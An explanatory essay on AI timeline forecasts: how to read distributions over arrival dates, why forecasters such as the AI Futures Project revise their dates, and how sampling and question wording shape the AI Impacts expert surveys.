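# Expert Surveys and Scenario Forecasts of AI Timelines, and How They Are Revised

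## What a timeline forecast says and what a sound revision looks like

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Survey researchers collect these estimates from AI scientists, and forecasting platforms collect them from volunteers. A few small research groups derive them from measured trends or write them out as scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a research organisation whose members include Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Both men have since revised their dates several times, sometimes later and sometimes earlier. To judge whether such a revision responds to evidence, a reader needs to know what the date summarises, which event it refers to, and how far a sound forecaster's date would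 have moved anyway.

### Reading a distribution over dates

A forecaster who is unsure of the date spreads probability over many years, and any single published date is a summary of that spread. Suppose that someone at the end of 2026 gives these chances for a milestone (the numbers are invented):

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
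| 2030 | 8% | 41% |
| 2031 | 6% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| 2033–2040 | 22% | 74% |
| 2041–2060 | 16% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

The modal date, the most likely single year, is 2028. The median date, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2032. The 10–90% range runs from 2028 to 2060. The mode is earlier than the median because the milestone cannot arrive before today but may arrive very late. About half of the probability falls in 2032 or later, but it is spread over so many years that none of them is as likely as 2028. This forecaster can consider 2028 the most likely year and still think there is a 78% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of that year.

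Real forecasts can be more lopsided. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% date is five years before his median, while his 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

The *AI 2027* team built its story around a mode, the year judged most likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which a member of the team wrote, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Newspapers later compared the story's 2027 date with newer figures of a different kind and reported a delay. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts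 have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland objects to this comparison but concedes that the team had not displayed its old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

Several of those newspapers had reported a third kind of number, the date the group's model gives when every parameter is set to its median. This date can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs with randomly drawn parameters, because a few draws can delay arrival by decades, while others can bring it forward by only a few years.

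### Milestones, conditions and the time horizon

Forecasters attach their dates to quite different events.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | People could build machines that outperform human workers in every occupation and cost less |
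| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Somewhat stronger than AC: an AI matches a company's coding staff with everyone as good as its best coder, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
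| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AGI has no row because there is no agreement on what event the term refers to. AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as a loose label for the whole bundle. However, it still uses AGI to mean TED-AI in the charts of its own forecast revisions.

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL include a cost condition, so a machine that outperforms every lawyer but costs ten times as much does not count. FAOL concerns what people could build, whether or not anyone has built it, while AC depends on what one company would prefer. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and neither is directly comparable to a date for AC because the events are different. Even one person's dates for different events can be years apart. Around the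 turn of 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI, so a journalist who quoted the AC date in one article and the TED-AI date in the next would make him seem to have pushed his forecast back by two and a half years.

A single series can also combine forecasts of different events. AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018, but the entry for November 2020 is based on a remark about a "point of no return", and the one for November 2023 on the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. The list is therefore useful as a rough history but a poor basis for measuring changes of a year or two.

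A conditional forecast, one that holds only if some stated condition is met, needs the same care. In August 2026 AI Futures Project announced that its dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it, for instance. Its supplementary notes had earlier implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were leaving them out. Removing possible delays from a forecast can only make the median earlier. Other forecasters condition on arrival before some cutoff, which has a similar effect. In the invented table, 90% of the probability lies before the end of 2060, so the median given arrival by then is the year in which the cumulative probability passes 45%, which is 2031. If only 60% lay before the cutoff, the median would be the year in which it passes 30%.

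Many recent forecasts start from the time horizon, a measurement developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human working time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Both horizons are measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

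A forecaster gets a date by extrapolating the growth of the horizon and guessing how long a horizon the milestone requires. Early in 2026, Lifland put the horizon required for AC at about 125 years of human work, as AI Futures Project confirmed in an exchange with readers, and Kokotajlo put it at three years. The gap is more than five doublings, which would take about two and a half calendar years if growth stayed exponential at the 5.5 months per doubling that both men then assumed.

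What the horizon measures is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark builders favour tidy tasks because a machine has to be able to grade them, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons. His objection matters most when forecasters use a horizon to predict a milestone, because even a perfectly regular trend on tidy tasks can leave open how long a horizon an AI would need on those tasks before it could replace an engineer.

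### What may drift and what may not

If a forecaster gives a 40% probability to arrival by the end of 2036 but expects, on average, to give 50% a year from now, she already has grounds for 50% and should revise today. Under sound beliefs, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. This is called the martingale property. It rules out a drift in the average that she could have foreseen, but it allows large revisions. It also allows many small revisions in one direction, provided that they are balanced by a small chance of a large revision in the other.

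The property covers the probability of a fixed event. A median date is free to drift. Take a milestone with a constant 5% chance of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived yet, and a forecaster who knows this for certain. The chance of no arrival within t years is 0.95ᵗ, which falls to one half at

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

If a year passes without arrival, the chances for the years ahead stay the same, so the median is still 13.5 years away and the published date becomes one year later. After ten such years the date is ten years later, although the forecaster has made no mistake and learnt nothing new about the pace of AI.

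Her probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date equals the average of the values it could take a year later, weighted by their likelihood. With a 5% chance of arrival each year, her probability of arrival within ten years starts at 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the first year passes without the milestone, nine years remain and the probability falls to 37%. If the milestone arrives that year, the probability rises to 100%. Weighting 37% by 0.95 and 100% by 0.05 gives 40% again. But the milestone has not yet arrived, so the record of revised timelines shows only the slow decline and not the jump to 100%.

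The passage of time alone can push a forecaster's median later, by an amount that depends on how much probability she had placed on the time now past. If she had given it p%, her new median is the old (50 + p/2)th percentile. In the invented table, 2027 carried 8%, so once it has passed without arrival the median moves to the 54th percentile, which falls in 2033 instead of 2032. A forecaster who had given 2027 only 1% would move to the 50.5th percentile, which would delay her median by only weeks. By this formula, the passage of time explains little of Kokotajlo's shift from 2028 to the end of 2030. If the years around his median carried about 10% each, he would have needed to put about half of his probability on the nine months that had gone by for time alone to explain the shift.

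Forecasters sometimes announce which way they expect their forecasts to move. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected his next update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines. Read strictly, that expectation was a reason to update immediately. But he may have meant that a small move earlier was likely, balanced by an unlikely large move later. A median is also not a martingale, so a consistent forecaster can expect their median to move. Lifland followed the textbook approach of including an expected correction in his current forecast. When the old *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder (SC) at December 2028, he gave 2030 as his own median because he suspected that undiscovered mistakes in the model made its date too early.

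### Four causes of a changed date

A published date can change because of new data about AI. It can also change without any new information about AI, because time has passed or because the model, the definition, the condition or the respondents changed.

A clear case of new data came in the autumn of 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that around 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Before that, Kokotajlo had put his median for SAR at the end of 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that he and his co-authors now all think SAR will likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

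In December 2025, by contrast, AI Futures Project moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, and it attributes more of the change to improvements in its model than to anything observed since the previous forecast. The old model had, among other things, ignored diminishing returns to software research. Correcting an error is a good reason to change a date, but the new date does not mean that AI progress slowed by three to five years.

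Forecasts are often revised because of both new data and changed judgement. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newly evaluated models and a revised METR task suite with a faster trend. But he also cut the 80% horizon that he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the cut alone moves the forecast about six months earlier under plain exponential growth, perhaps a third of the shift. His impression was itself a response to something new, so data and judgement are hard to separate here.

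Changes in a forecast's definition or conditions are easier to miss because the chart label can stay the same. The August 2026 dates are conditional on progress at full technical speed, but earlier dates had no consistent condition, so a small difference between the two sets is hard to interpret.

The last cause is a change in who responds, which can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five respondents give medians of 2032, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2080, so the middle one is 2045. If someone who says 2034 replaces the person who said 2060 in the next survey, the middle value becomes 2035, ten years earlier, although every returning respondent gave the same answer as before. This can always happen in a repeated cross-section, which draws a new sample each time, but it can happen in a panel, which questions the same people again, only when members leave or join. It can also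 happen in small teams. Brendan Halstead added his own forecasts to the AI Futures Project's update for the first time in August 2026, so an average of the team's forecasts would have changed even if the others had kept theirs the same.

### Over-reaction, under-reaction and short records

A forecaster over-reacts if she changes her forecast more than the news warrants and under-reacts if she changes it too little. Outsiders seldom know how much change the news warranted, so Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that works without that knowledge. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p as p(1 − p), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. A sound forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

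In their example, a person waits to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, her estimate drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty.

Too much movement for the certainty gained suggests over-reaction. The probability swings up and back, and the forecaster ends up hardly surer than before. Too little movement suggests under-reaction, where the probability creeps towards 0 or 1 in steps that an observer could have predicted. When Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% too much movement on average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong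 Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If that carries over to AI, forecasters would revise too much after each model release and too little after the rare result that ought to change their minds.

A wider range after a revision doesn't prove that the forecaster reasoned badly, because new data should narrow a range only on average. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range for AC, the project replied that it should in expectation, but that evidence for longer timelines might widen the range by spreading probability over more years of the late tail.

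The blogger thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters should have made many of their November 2026 revisions months earlier, and worried that some were now going too far.

Three or four revisions in one direction are only weak evidence of under-reaction, which means revising less than the evidence warrants. If a sound forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go either way, three in a row will agree a quarter of the time, and four an eighth. If an under-reactor repeats her previous direction 70% of the time, four revisions will agree with probability 0.7³, or 34%, so such a run raises the odds of under-reaction by a factor of less than three. Readers also tend to notice mainly the forecasters who have had runs. For median dates the evidence is weaker still, because with the constant 5% chance, four successive yearly slips have a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81%, even if the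 forecaster has made no mistake.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend their averaging test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. A revision from 40% to 55% contributes 0.0225, the square of the change, so reaching 3 would take more than 130 revisions of that size. They also prove that a single stream of very small moves can never establish irrationality. Irrationality is even harder to establish when a forecaster reports only an expected value, with no spread around it, because any sequence of values is likely under some process of news. A series of median dates with no spread gives an outsider still less to go on, since medians need not be a martingale.

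## Surveys of AI researchers repeated since 2016

Most claims about what AI researchers as a profession expect come from one survey, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013. They sent a short questionnaire to four groups, including people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and the hundred most cited authors in AI. About 170 of some 550 people replied. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence as one that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answer for 50% fell between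 2040 and 2050.

Grace's survey kept the abbreviation HLMI but defined it much more strictly, as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its first date for HLMI, 2061, therefore does not show that researchers had grown more pessimistic since 2013. People still confuse the two definitions. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), presents the results of Grace's 2023 survey with Müller and Bostrom's definition, which makes the respondents look more cautious than they were.

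### Four rounds of one questionnaire

Grace's survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

| Round | Venues | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate |
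|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts only the working addresses among the 20,066 that the team collected for the 2023 round. In the 2024 round, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. That is 8% of the invitations, but if mistaken invitations were equally common among people who did not reply, the response rate among eligible researchers was still about 10%.

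Removing nearly a quarter of the responses is a little awkward for AI Impacts, because Grace had listed the exclusion of 20% of completed questionnaires among the weaknesses of a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its own survey's methods. But AI Impacts had a good reason to drop people who should never have been invited, and keeping them would have been worse.

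The procedure has stayed much the same. Before the survey goes out, test respondents work through the questions and say aloud what they take them to mean. The team looks up the authors' email addresses, announces the survey in advance, and then sends an invitation that describes the topic vaguely (in 2023, as "the future of AI progress"). It pays respondents, typically $50, and sends many reminders. Most questions go to a random 5–50% of respondents, so that the survey can include more questions while taking each person about 15 minutes. The number of people whose answers contribute to any one date is therefore well below the reported total of respondents.

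The wording of the questions has barely changed since 2016, which is the surveys' most useful feature for comparisons over time. Another team, Zhang and colleagues, ran a follow-up in 2019, during the long gap between the first two rounds. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), that team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so most of its results don't belong in the same series.

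### Where the dates went

Each date below is the year in which the respondents' combined forecast reaches 50%. Analysts calculate this year by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

| Round | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
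| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 | about 120 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Some accounts, including AI Impacts' own from 2023 onwards, give the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2060 instead of 2059. The difference only affects whether the next change in the forecast was twelve or thirteen years.

That move is the largest in the HLMI series, and it took about fifteen months. The 2024 round brought the date forward by another five years. The calendar date barely moved in the six years before 2022, but the respondents of 2022 were probably somewhat more bullish than those of 2016. A group that gave HLMI the same chance of arriving in every year would have kept it 45 years away and answered 2067 in 2022, eight years later than the actual answer of 2059. Few people hold such a simple view, so eight years is an upper estimate of the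 shift.

The same correction applies to the latest change, although it is smaller. The combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which implies a chance of roughly 3% that it would arrive in the fourteen months before the next round. If respondents had learned only that HLMI had not arrived in those months, the median would have moved to the 51.5th percentile of the old forecast, probably a year or so later than 2047. The next round's median was 2042, about six years earlier than that.

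The FAOL dates have moved less steadily. Between 2016 and 2022 FAOL moved almost thirty years later while HLMI moved two years earlier, and it is hard to think of AI news that would have pushed the two in opposite directions. The 2016 sample was small, each question reached only part of it, and when a milestone is more than a century away, a slight change in someone's probabilities can move the date by decades. Since 2022 the two series have moved much more alike. From 2022 to 2023 FAOL dropped by 48 years and HLMI by 12, but the remaining time shrank by about 35% for both. In the following round it shrank by 25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. FAOL is so much further away in every round largely because of how the survey asks the two questions.

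### A new sample each time

The survey is a repeated cross-section. Each round estimates what researchers who publish at certain venues think at that time, and the difference between two rounds estimates how much that population's opinion has changed. If the samples are comparable, a policymaker can use the survey to get a reasonable answer about whether the field now expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than it did in 2022.

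Whether anyone revised a forecast is a different matter. Take the five-year move between 2023 and 2024. It could mean that nearly everyone moved by about five years, or that a minority moved by twenty while the rest stood still. Perhaps many people moved later and slightly more moved earlier by a larger amount. A fourth possibility is that nobody moved and the people with late dates stopped publishing. The published medians would look the same in every case, but only in the first would it be fair to describe researchers as adjusting steadily to new evidence. The tests for over-reaction and under-reaction have nothing to work on here either, because each respondent supplies only one set of probabilities. (A few people have presumably answered more than once, as AI Impacts notes. Linking their answers would turn them into a small panel.)

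The largest shift, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, is also the hardest to interpret because both the available AI systems and the survey sample changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues, and the sample almost quadrupled. If researchers publishing at the four new venues had always expected HLMI earlier than those publishing at NeurIPS and ICML, adding them would have made the forecast date earlier even if ChatGPT had changed no one's forecast.

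The new venues could explain the whole shift only if their authors expected HLMI much sooner than NeurIPS and ICML authors did. Suppose that NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a 40% chance of HLMI by 2047 in both 2022 and 2023, and that half of the 2023 respondents came from the new venues (both proportions are invented). The newcomers would then have to average 60% for the combined forecast to reach 50%. A 20-point gap is hard to believe between people who read the same papers and often publish at several of these venues. A five-point gap is quite possible, and would account for a quarter of the shift. The new venues may therefore have contributed something, but changed opinion better explains most of the shift.

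AI Impacts reports that answers on existential risk after the survey's expansion were similar to those in earlier rounds, which is indirect evidence that the new respondents were not radically different from earlier ones. They could still have differed on timelines. A more direct check is to compare the 2022 sample with only the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML.

The list of venues stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, which makes the five-year move easier to trust in that respect. But the pool of researchers still changes every year. Doctoral students enter it when they publish a first paper, and senior researchers drop out when they join companies that keep their work secret. In a fast-growing field, newcomers could shift the average noticeably within a few years.

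### Who answers and who does not

Critics of the survey have mostly worried that people alarmed about AI are more willing to take part. AI Impacts designed many of its checks for the survey's questions about human extinction, and some of them apply better than others to its forecasts of AI timelines.

Nearly everyone who starts the survey finishes it. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. People most often skipped the question about how many years it would take until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, which 10% left unanswered. AI Impacts calculates that the median extinction risk would still have been 5% in the worst case, where everyone who left the survey or skipped the extinction questions was among the least worried. Similarly, if a tenth of the people who began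 the survey had failed to give a date, and all of them had put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at zero, the combined chance would fall from 50% to 45%, and the median would move later by a few years.

The same reasoning cannot rule out a large bias from people who never started the survey. With a response rate of 15%, the true average forecast for 2047 could be anywhere between 7.5% and 92.5%, depending on what the other 85% think. No survey of this kind can exclude such extremes by arithmetic alone, so AI Impacts has to argue that whether people responded had little to do with their views.

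Its evidence for this is fairly good, if circumstantial. The invitation doesn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, but they can see only the first three pages before they have to answer something, and extinction first comes up on the third. Changing the logos and affiliations on the invitation made little difference to the response rate. A tiny informal poll suggested that around 10% of non-respondents might have refused because they dislike this sort of exercise, which Grace thinks is too high. The response rate is ordinary for such a large mailing. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% but led her to expect only about 10% for lists of over 20,000 people.

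For the 2023 survey, the team also looked up public details about many non-respondents. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. Their underrepresentation makes the published date slightly too late. If they were half of the people invited, they would be 42% of the respondents. If they also gave a probability 15 points higher on average than the rest for a given year, restoring them to their proper share would raise the combined probability by 1.2 points. Near the median, that would move the date earlier by less than a year or so.

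AI safety researchers are probably over-represented among the respondents, as Grace concedes. When she excludes everyone who had thought more than a little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster is still 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is better evidence about the risk figure than about the dates, because it doesn't show whether the less engaged respondents also expect HLMI in the same year. However, only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so even if they strongly favored early dates, they could shift the result only modestly.

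The 2026 review raises a broader concern about selection, which is that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Inviting every author whose address the team can find reduces this problem at the invitation stage, but the whole population is still selected by the optimism that led people to choose a career in AI.

### The missing company researchers

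The researchers who ran the survey think its 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies. According to Portfolio, they think so because these companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Both groups expected AI agents to progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, but the academics were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of that divide, and the researchers were discussing scenarios of self-improving AI, not giving dates for HLMI. But the finding suggests that the survey's HLMI date would be earlier if its sample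 included more company staff.

Counting company staff in proportion to their numbers might not change the results much. If they made up 5% of the sample when they should be 10%, and put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 80% while the whole sample averaged 50%, correcting their share would raise the average by less than two points. Their underrepresentation is a serious problem only if one thinks their answers deserve extra weight because they have seen unreleased models and internal measurements. But people who expect powerful AI soon have an extra reason to join such companies, and employees often own shares in them, so their earlier dates may reflect selection and financial interest as much as knowledge.

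The gap in coverage also affects the trend. If the companies' staff forecast earlier dates and have been dropping out of the survey pool each year, the survey has understated how fast the whole profession's opinion moved. The correction for this would be small and in the opposite direction to the one for the new venues.

### Answers from December 2024

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. The answers therefore don't reflect any progress made in 2025 or 2026. The date of 2042 reflects opinion at the end of 2024, and anyone who compares it with a forecast from autumn 2026 is comparing people who had very different information.

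In April 2025, four months after the survey, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, fourteen years earlier than the researchers' median for HLMI. Part of that gap comes from the difference in milestones, since his definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks. Four months of news can't explain much of the rest, so he and the researchers must have interpreted largely the same evidence very differently.

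The earlier rounds also can't be used to predict what the same population would say now. The last two shifts were twelve years and then five, which could reflect fading surprise or a steady trend that the new venues exaggerated in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace calls the answers rough estimates, useful chiefly as a reason for more careful analysis.

### Two smaller polls

Two newer surveys of researchers seem to fill the gap after December 2024. The first is part of a report on the future of AI research, written by a panel of experts and published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025. The survey was run only once and had 475 respondents, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This opinion is about a method and includes no date, so someone could hold it and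 still expect HLMI by 2042 through ideas not yet discovered.

The second is far more recent. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, participants had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. It produced these answers:

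| View of AGI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never achievable | 3.9% |

The first two rows add up to 46.6%, so the middle respondent falls early in the group that expects AGI in three to five years, around 2029. The gap between this date and 2042 does not by itself show that researchers have shortened their timelines by more than a decade, because the earlier date is the middle of 103 single guesses and the later one is the year in which many people's combined probabilities reach one half. AGI as Cybernews defined it is also a much easier milestone than HLMI.

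The sample is also too small to give a firm date. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, a share of 46.6% among 103 people would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, so the median respondent could belong in the "within two years" group. Contributors to preprints may also differ from NeurIPS authors, which could by itself explain a difference between the two surveys.

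In October 2026, 52.4% of the Cybernews respondents believed that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, in the French magazine Alliancy, puts the share at 69.6% for superintelligence. The drop from the AAAI survey's 76% to Cybernews' 52.4% nineteen months later is weak evidence of growing confidence in current methods, because the two polls asked different questions of different people. A further 26.2% of the Cybernews respondents said only that current methods might be enough. Such polls are better at showing how much researchers disagree at one moment. About 23 of the 103 respondents believed that AGI had already arrived and four that it never could, which suggests that many of them disagreed about what would count as AGI, and not only about when it would come.

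## How question wording and aggregation move a survey's median

The 2023 survey's date for HLMI, 2047, combines answers from two groups who saw different versions of the same question. One group's answers give 2040 and the other's give 2057. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the survey is also a controlled experiment on wording. Turning the answers into a single date requires further choices, some of which can also move the date by decades.

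### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues split participants evenly between two question wordings and kept each person on one wording throughout the survey to avoid confusion. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording estimated how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Those given the fixed-years wording estimated how likely HLMI was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The HLMI question received 875 usable answers in the first wording and 837 in the second.

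Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way. If she thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" to one question and "50%" to the other. The median answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, don't match up like this:

| Fixed probabilities | Median answer | Fixed years | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
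| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The median respondent gives a 50% chance after 20 years under the first wording and after 40 years under the second. The time to a 10% chance also doubles.

This gap is too large to be due to chance. With groups this large, the standard error of the difference between their average probabilities is at most 2.4 percentage points. The fixed-years group gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years, while the other group's combined curve reached 50% after 17 years. At 20 years, the groups therefore differ by at least 15 points, more than six standard errors.

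The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and does so for narrower milestones. The median respondent given this wording put a 50% chance on machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents named a 50% date earlier than 2043.

Random assignment shows that the wording caused the difference, but not which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. Nobody answered both versions, so the result doesn't prove that any particular person was inconsistent. But two random halves of one population should agree apart from noise, so many respondents probably have no settled distribution over dates and construct one when asked. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that the experts disagree.

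The cause of this effect is not yet known. Respondents may take the years listed in the question as a hint about the relevant range and spread their percentages over it, or they may hesitate to give a high probability to something so drastic. A survey could distinguish these explanations by asking a random half of respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If people follow the hint, the median for "within 20 years" should rise towards 50%, because 20 years would be the longest period listed. If they are reluctant to give high probabilities, it should stay near 30%.

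### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, with FAOL 69 years later in the 2023 round. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. FAOL also requires only that such machines could be built, so if anything it should come first.

The preprint of the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), suggests several possible causes without choosing between them. Each implies something that a later survey could check:

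| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science | Adding the instruction to the FAOL question would bring its date much closer |
| FAOL respondents first think about particular jobs | Putting the same job questions before HLMI would make its date later |
| Respondents include physical work when they think of occupations but not of tasks | The gap would nearly vanish for desk jobs |
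| Respondents forecast the adoption of AI in occupations instead of its feasibility | Checking that they had understood the question would make FAOL earlier |

The missing instruction about disruption is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Adamczewski's recalculation has the FAOL forecast reaching 20% only in 2051, so it is still below 20% in 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance of a disaster holding back science enough to prevent full automation by 2047. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but the average one is unlikely to be.

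Physical work doesn't explain much either. Respondents expect machines to take over the job of an AI researcher later than HLMI, although the job involves little manual work. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. The adoption explanation is harder to assess. Both questions tell respondents to think of feasibility, so respondents would have to misread the occupation question as being about adoption much more often than the HLMI question. That is possible, because people who read about automating a profession can easily picture the whole profession disappearing.

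Thinking about particular jobs looks like the best of the four explanations. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they have named themselves as likely to be automated late. Anyone who gives that occupation a distant date can't consistently give FAOL an earlier one. HLMI respondents never have to look for the hardest case, and the survey's separate questions on single tasks suggest that they don't do so unprompted. Respondents to those questions put solving a long-standing mathematical problem 27 years away, three years later than HLMI, even though HLMI includes that task. Only around 250 people answered each task question, so the three-year gap could be noise.

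If this explanation is right, respondents thought more carefully about the FAOL date than about the other date. Their FAOL answers could also be more biased, because searching for hard cases may lead people to dwell on obstacles.

A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI estimate than to the FAOL one. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated at a constant rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything, and Grace and colleagues see no clear relation between the two.

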